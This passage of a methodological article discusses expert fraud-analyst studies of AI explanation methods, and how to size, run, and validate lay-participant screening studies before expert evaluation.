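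The base rate can also affect how people behave, which the formula does not account for. The error rates in the table imply that the analysts approved between 74 and 81 percent of the payments in each arm, although half were fraudulent. They approved similar shares in the second study, where the base rate was realistic. They seem to have relied on their usual expectations about fraud, which did not apply to the first sample. Lay participants would have had no such expectations, so an artificial base rate might affect them less.

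### Measuring errors in money

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. For the second study, Amarasinghe and colleagues created a measure called percent dollar regret. It is the money that wrong decisions cost the merchant, as a percentage of what it would have earned if every decision had been right:

PDR = 100 × Σᵢ vᵢ × [Dᵢ × (β + δλ) + Aᵢ × α] / Σᵢ vᵢ × Lᵢ × (1 + λ).

Here vᵢ is the value of payment i. Lᵢ is 1 if the payment is legitimate, Dᵢ is 1 if it is legitimate but the analyst declined it, and Aᵢ is 1 if it is fraudulent but the analyst approved it. Otherwise they are 0. The remaining letters stand for the costs and benefits of a decision:

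- λ is the value of the customer's future purchases, as a multiple of this payment. The researchers set it at 3, partly because customers returned 2.3 times a year on average.
- β is the chance that a declined customer does not complete the purchase with another card. The data could not show this, so the researchers assumed 0.5.
- δ is the chance that a declined customer never comes back, which they set at 0.1.
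- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment. It includes the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. The paper gives it as −3, but it has to be 3 in this formula, which adds up losses.

Approving a legitimate $100 payment is therefore worth $400 to the merchant. Declining it costs $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300.

Suppose two analysts each review the same 20 payments of $100, three of which are fraudulent. If every decision were right, the merchant would earn 17 × $400 = $6,800. The first analyst approves everything, which costs $900, a regret of 13.2 percent. The second catches two frauds, misses the third and declines two honest customers, which costs $300 + $160 = $460, a regret of 6.8 percent. Both analysts made three errors and have an accuracy of 85 percent, but the first cost the merchant about twice as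 much.

### The second fraud study

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real base rate of 15 percent, added the two placebo arms and let analysts pass payments to a senior colleague. The researchers counted each such payment as a correct decision but added ten minutes to the time. They later presented the study at AAAI, a large AI conference. The table gives the results as percentages, except for the time.

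| Arm | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5 | 79 s | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Score | 8.9 | 51 s | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 2.2 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 s | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 s | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 58 s | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
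| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56 s | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62 s | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations did not significantly improve anything compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Regret did not differ significantly between any of the arms, even when the researchers recalculated it with many other values for the costs.

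The two studies' results on explanations are therefore more similar than their conclusions suggest. Neither study found that explanations made analysts significantly more accurate than the score alone. The score itself lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost six in the second. The base rate can't explain this difference by arithmetic alone, because the score would still have lowered accuracy in the first study at 15 percent fraud. The analysts must have used the score differently, or chance played a part. The first study's arms were small, and the drop it reported as significant had a p-value of 0.08. Several features changed between the studies at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

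The results also show why accuracy was the wrong measure. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret.

Regret has a weakness too, because a few large payments can change it considerably. With LIME, the analysts caught the same share of frauds as with random features and declined fewer honest customers. LIME would have had the lower regret if every payment had been worth the same, but its regret was 11.6 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for random features. The difference must come from the value of the payments that the analysts got wrong. Each arm contained different payments, so part of the difference is probably luck.

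A realistic base rate also makes it harder to detect differences. With 15 percent fraud, an arm of 500 payments contains only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about 37 with the score alone and 29 with TreeSHAP, a difference that could be chance or a real and expensive disadvantage of TreeSHAP. At a base rate of 50 percent, the same number of reviews would have included 250 frauds. Researchers can get the benefit of both designs by including extra frauds and giving them less weight in the analysis, but then the sample may not match what the analysts expect, as happened in the first study.

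The times also need care because they include ten minutes for every payment that analysts passed on. With the score, the share of payments they passed on fell by 3.7 percentage points. That accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds they saved, so most of the saving came from asking for help less often rather than reviewing each payment faster. The ten-minute penalty also explains the whole gap between TreeSHAP and random features. Without it, their averages would be about 48 and 49 seconds. The shorter published time for random features is therefore poor evidence that analysts had learned to skip explanations.

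### What the analysts noticed

The analysts could tell real explanations from placebos. When the explanations showed random or irrelevant features, they reported less confidence and rated the available information much worse, even though they had the same payment data and score. But they did not pass on more payments, and their results were similar.

Real explanations made the analysts feel more confident. They were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone, 27 percent with TreeSHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. So even professionals felt most confident with LIME, the method with the highest regret. In the first study, the same analysts had liked LIME least. Jesus and colleagues thought this was because its explanations varied so little, with one feature appearing in almost 90 percent of them. The two studies used different questions,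 but the change suggests that experts' ratings are no more stable than those of lay people.

The analysts also said it would have helped to know how accurate similar explanations had been for earlier payments and whether the highlighted details matched their team's past decisions. One suggested putting the important details in a single window to avoid scrolling. Lay participants would be unlikely to make these requests because they have no past decisions to compare and see only a few details on the screen.

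### Three analysts and a fixed order

Both fraud studies began with the payment data alone, then added the score and then the explanations, so any improvement could come from practice. In the second study, the three participants' confidence rose from stage to stage, which may reflect the extra information or more experience with the task. They had also reviewed 900 payments with explanations in the first study, so they were no longer new to these methods.

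Having more experts does not solve this problem. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images first without AI, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its explanations. The paper reports that explanations significantly increased confidence and trust compared with the AI's diagnoses alone. But every clinician had already practised in two phases before seeing an explanation, and practice may account for some of the increase.

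Amarasinghe and colleagues used statistical models to account for differences between their three analysts, and the main results held. Such models can correct for one analyst being slower than another, but they cannot show how a fourth analyst would have used the explanations. The three were all the analysts available for this work, so the study covered this merchant's whole group of users. Another company's analysts might have less experience, more time or a different model to check.

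## Choosing which methods go on to the expert study

A lay study meant to shorten a list of explanation methods needs enough participants to show real differences between the methods, and a rule for using the results to choose which ones go on to the expert study.

### How many participants a lay study needs

Suppose lay participants answer 60 percent of the questions correctly without an explanation, and researchers want to notice a method that raises this to 70 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. This chance is the study's power. Each arm then needs this many independent answers:

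n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent error rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The second bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting an improvement half as large, from 60 to 65 percent, takes about four times as many answers.

The study does not need 353 people per arm, because each participant can answer 30 questions. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who has misread the heatmaps will get many questions wrong, so 30 answers from one person tell researchers less than 30 answers from different people. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, deals with the same problem in farm animals, which resemble others in their herd, and multiplies the sample by a design effect:

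D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ.

Here b is the number of answers per person. The within-person correlation, ρ, is 0 if a person's answers are unrelated and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong. With 30 answers per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, D is 3.9. Each arm then needs 353 × 3.9 ≈ 1,377 answers, or about 46 people. Doubling the test to 60 questions reduces this only to 41 people, and adding more questions can't bring it below 36.

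If the correlation is 0.2, the study needs 80 people per arm, so estimating the correlation from a pilot is safer than guessing it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* describes a 2025 study that fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, used it to simulate studies with up to 500, and chose a sample of 300. Simulated participants are a poor substitute for a pilot. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), language models that imitated real people exaggerated the effects in most experiments. Sample sizes based on one such simulation were 3 to 20 participants per condition, but detecting the real effects required 21 to 145.

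Results vary with the questions as well as the participants, so if everyone sees the same 30 X-rays, adding participants makes the result more certain for those X-rays but not for others. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments that measure reaction times repeatedly, for example 40 people with 40 items each.

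Researchers also have to recruit more people than they need. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) calculated that it needed 230 participants, recruited 324 and excluded 90 who failed attention checks. A study that kept participants at the same rate as Colin and colleagues would have to recruit 73 people to end up with 46.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis. The required sample size can differ enormously between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) reports a calculation, based on its own results under six conditions, that gave a required sample of 154 for one dataset and 22,395 for another. The second figure probably means that accuracy hardly differed between the conditions, so a study of ordinary size would be unlikely to find a difference.

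### Testing eight methods at once

Eight methods can share one baseline arm. With 46 people per arm, this nine-arm study needs 414 people, while eight separate studies, each with its own baseline, would need 736. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* explains that clinical researchers use shared control groups for the same reason.

Making eight comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. If no method has any effect and the comparisons are independent, at least one will look significant in 34 percent of studies. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold for each method from 5 percent to 0.625 percent. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.73, and the study requires about 75 people per arm instead of 46. Dunnett's test, which allows for the shared baseline, requires about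 72. Comparing the methods with each other as well brings the total to 36 comparisons and requires about 96 people per arm.

Statisticians disagree about whether such a correction is always necessary. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that it should not be required when a trial tests distinct treatments. Of the 97 trials reviewed in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, 34 had adjusted their sample size for multiple comparisons.

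There is little reason to apply a strict correction for multiple comparisons in a screen, because a false positive adds only one unnecessary arm to the expert study. If researchers keep 46 people per arm but apply the Bonferroni threshold, power falls from 80 to 53 percent, so they would reject almost half the useful methods. They can apply the strict correction in the expert study instead.

### What a screen yields

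Statistical power is the probability that a study with lay participants will detect a real effect on the proxy task. Researchers also need to know how often the screen selects methods that help experts. For example, two of eight methods might be useful to experts, and the screen might pass 80 percent of useful methods and 30 percent of useless ones. The 30 percent is far above the statistical error rate because a method can help lay people with the proxy task without helping experts.

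On average, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 useful methods and 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 useless methods advance. A screen whose results are unrelated to the final task passes useful and useless methods at the same rate, set here to 42.5 percent so that the same total number advance on average. The table treats the methods' results as independent.

| | Assumed screen | Screen unrelated to the final task |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that advance, on average | 3.4 | 3.4 |
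| Useful methods among them | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| Useful share | 47% | 25% |
| Chance of dropping at least one useful method | 36% | 82% |
| Chance of dropping both | 4% | 33% |

Both screens drop the same number of methods, so a researcher can't tell them apart by that count alone. The unrelated screen leaves the share of useful methods at the original 25 percent, as choosing methods at random would.

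Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, express this arithmetic as odds in a model of drug development. The odds that a candidate is good after the screen are the odds before it, multiplied by the pass rate of good candidates and divided by that of bad ones. Here, 2/6 × 0.8/0.3 = 0.89, or eight useful methods for every nine useless ones. Each further stage multiplies the odds again. But an early stage can agree well with the next one and still be unrelated to the final outcome. For example, simulated users that predicted lay participants' results perfectly would not help if those results did not predict the experts' results.

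A larger lay study reduces chance errors but can't improve transfer. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two problems in one measure of a proxy's quality, developed for companies that test changes to online products:

quality = r / √(1 + s² / v²).

For explanation methods, r is the correlation between their true effects on the two tasks, s is the typical error of a measured effect on the proxy task, and v is the spread of the true effects on that task. With 46 people per arm, s is about 3.6 percentage points. If r is 0.8 and v is 5 points, the quality is then 0.65. Quadrupling the number of people raises it to 0.75, but it cannot exceed 0.8 however many people take part.

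The best proxy task can therefore depend on the size of the study. A second task with a correlation of 0.7 but twice the spread would have a quality of 0.66 with 46 people per arm, slightly better than the first task. With four times as many people, its quality would rise to 0.69, but the first task would be clearly better.

### When screening saves money

Let L be the cost of a lay arm and E the cost of an expert arm. Testing all eight methods and a baseline on experts costs 9E. With the assumed screen, researchers pay for nine lay arms, then an average of 3.4 expert arms and an expert baseline, so the cost is 9L + 4.4E. Screening is cheaper if 9L < 4.6E, which means that a lay arm has to cost less than about 51 percent of an expert arm. With n methods, of which m advance on average, the condition is

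L / E < (n − m) / (n + 1).

But screening first also finds fewer useful methods. If the expert study identifies every useful method it tests, testing everything costs 4.5E per useful method found. Screening first costs (9L + 4.4E) / 1.6 per useful method, which is lower only if a lay arm costs less than about 31 percent of an expert arm. With the unrelated screen, each useful method costs about 5.2E even if the lay study is free, so that screen raises the cost per useful method although it lowers the total cost.

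Screening with lay participants does not always save money. The study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) paid each participant $6.10 for 15 minutes, so 73 recruits would cost about $445 per arm. Suppose experts in one arm review 500 card payments at a minute each, and an analyst's hour costs $100. The expert arm then costs about $830, and the lay arm costs 53 percent of that, which is slightly too much to save anything. At $300 an hour, the lay arm costs only 18 percent as much as the expert arm. These figures exclude the work of designing the proxy task and arranging access to experts.

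It may also be better to count the analysts' hours than money. In this example, screening reduces those hours from 75 to about 37, which matters more than a few hundred dollars if the company has only three analysts.

### Dropping failures or picking a winner

The strictest rule sends only the best-scoring method to the experts. This rule needs few participants, which *A Bayesian pick-the-winner design in a randomized phase II clinical trial* describes as an advantage in early cancer trials. If lay participants score 70 percent with one method and 60 percent with another, a study with about ten people per method will rank the two correctly nine times out of ten.

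The rule produces a winner even if no method works. If eight useless methods all leave participants at 60 percent, and each arm has 46 people, the highest of the eight scores will average almost 64 percent by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A researcher who plans the expert study around the inflated score will recruit too few experts. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) avoids the inflation by choosing the winner with one part of the data and estimating its effect with another. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that some corrections make the estimate too uncertain to show whether the winner is worth using.

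Picking one winner also discards every other useful method, and the winner changes between studies. Nofshin and colleagues note that LIME was the best method for counterfactual simulation in one study, while explanations using typical examples were best in another. With the screen assumed above, sending the experts one randomly chosen passing method would give them a useful method about half the time, while sending all the passing methods would do so 96 percent of the time.

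Researchers can instead drop only clear failures, but a method that is not significantly better than the baseline has not necessarily failed. Suppose participants score 62 percent with a method and 60 percent without it. With 46 people per arm, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 points, which just excludes a 10-point benefit. With ten people per arm, it runs from about −13 to +17, so the result is almost uninformative and dropping the method would be a mistake.

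*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found no evidence that the effect of explanations on visual puzzles depended on whether the AI was right. But the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.37 to 1.86, so the effect could have depended strongly on the AI's correctness in either direction.

The next table compares three rules in the same study, with 46 people per arm. It assumes that the two useful methods raise lay participants' accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, that the other six have no effect, and that lay results carry over perfectly to experts.

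| Rule | Useful methods that pass | Useless methods that pass | Average number advancing | Useful share | Chance of dropping a useful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance if significantly better than the baseline | 80% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 91% | 36% |
| Drop only if the interval excludes a 10-point benefit | 98% | 23% | 3.3 | 59% | 5% |
| Advance only the best score | – | – | 1 | over 99% | 100% |

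The second rule sends about 1.6 more methods to the experts than the first, but makes losing a useful method much less likely. This suits screening, where nobody will later discover that a method was wrongly rejected. The rule also discourages small screening studies, because with too few participants the interval excludes nothing, every method advances, and the researchers need more expert time.

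If too many methods pass, researchers can rank them. *Screened selection design for randomised phase II oncology trials* (Yap, Pettitt and Billingham, 2013) combines screening and ranking for a pair of treatments. Each treatment must first show enough activity on its own, and then researchers choose the better one. In one version, they prefer a treatment only if it leads by a medically relevant margin.

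Researchers have to set the threshold for a meaningful benefit to suit the people in the lay study. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, found that online crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. This may reflect the tasks they were given, but a threshold suitable for experts could still be too strict for crowdworkers. An average can also hide a benefit. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses an experiment in which explanations made no overall difference, but improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

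### What it takes to validate a proxy task

The calculations above assume pass rates that nobody has measured for explanation methods. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measures such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as strokes. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) say that validation has to show both that patients who do better on the surrogate have better outcomes and that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

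People who do well on a proxy task may also do well on the final task just because they are attentive, so a correlation between their scores doesn't show which explanation method to choose. To choose methods, researchers need to compare each method's gain on the proxy task with its gain on the final task. They need to do this for several methods, because one method that helps on both tasks isn't enough to show that larger proxy gains go with larger final gains.

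The evidence for blood pressure comes from 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, and Manyara and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold for renal denervation, which is not a drug. A proxy task validated with heatmaps might likewise fail for written explanations. Many plausible surrogates also turn out to be poor. In one review of cancer trials, 52 percent of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival, and only 23 percent reached 0.85.

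Validating a proxy task also requires testing many explanation methods. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* uses a German institute's standard, under which a surrogate is good only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for R² is at least 0.72. Suppose researchers test eight explanation methods on both tasks and find a correlation of 0.9 between the results. The interval for R² runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, so the proxy task's value remains unclear. With the same correlation, they would need about 82 methods to meet the standard.

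Agreement between two studies can also be uninformative. Chen and Talwalkar report that tests with simulated users on the card-fraud task corroborated the finding that none of the three methods helped the analysts, but a filter that rejected every method would have produced the same result.

A large collection of experiments is not always enough either. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 online experiments that measured both quick proxies and a slow business outcome. A few experiments dominated the comparison so strongly that, for a typical proxy, the whole collection was only about as informative as ten experiments. The business outcome was also very noisy, like the final outcome in the fraud study.

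Provenzano describes another problem that applies to explanation studies. If the same people do both tasks, an arm that happens to contain more attentive people will score higher on both, and the tasks will appear to agree. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each arm in two and measuring the proxy effect in one half and the final effect in the other. When Provenzano's tests used the same customers to choose a change and to measure its benefit, the apparent benefit more than doubled for the simplest way of ranking proxies.

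An unvalidated proxy can still be useful for screening. According to the sarcoma analysis, there is not enough evidence to validate its surrogates for survival, but they are acceptable as main measures in mid-stage trials and as grounds for stopping a hopeless late-stage trial. Survival remains the main measure in the late-stage trials that decide whether a treatment works.

### What to fix in advance

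Researchers who choose the main measure after seeing the results can often find one that favours a method they like. With four unrelated measures, a useless method has a 19 percent chance of a significant difference on at least one of them. Pre-registration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, makes such choices visible. For a screen, the plan should state:

- the main measure, and whether researchers will report right and wrong model outputs separately
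- the smallest benefit that would justify an expert arm
- the rule for advancing or dropping a method, and how to choose if too many pass
- the grounds for excluding participants, and the number of people each arm needs after exclusions

Manyara and colleagues also ask researchers to name the outcome that a surrogate replaces, give any evidence that the surrogate is valid in that setting or state that there is none, and say how they plan to confirm the result. All three requests make sense for a proxy task.

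Before the full study, a small expert pilot can then show whether experts look at the explanation at all, and whether they already answer so well without it that no method could help. The pilot can't rank the methods, because six experts per arm with 30 cases each would measure a difference only to within about 19 points, assuming the same within-person correlation as before.

The pilot or the full expert study should also include one randomly chosen method that failed the screen. If it helps the experts, the screen was wrong to reject it, and the researchers can change the proxy task before using it again. Over several projects, including these methods would also give researchers both proxy and expert results for methods with low proxy scores, which they need to estimate how many useful methods the screen rejects.
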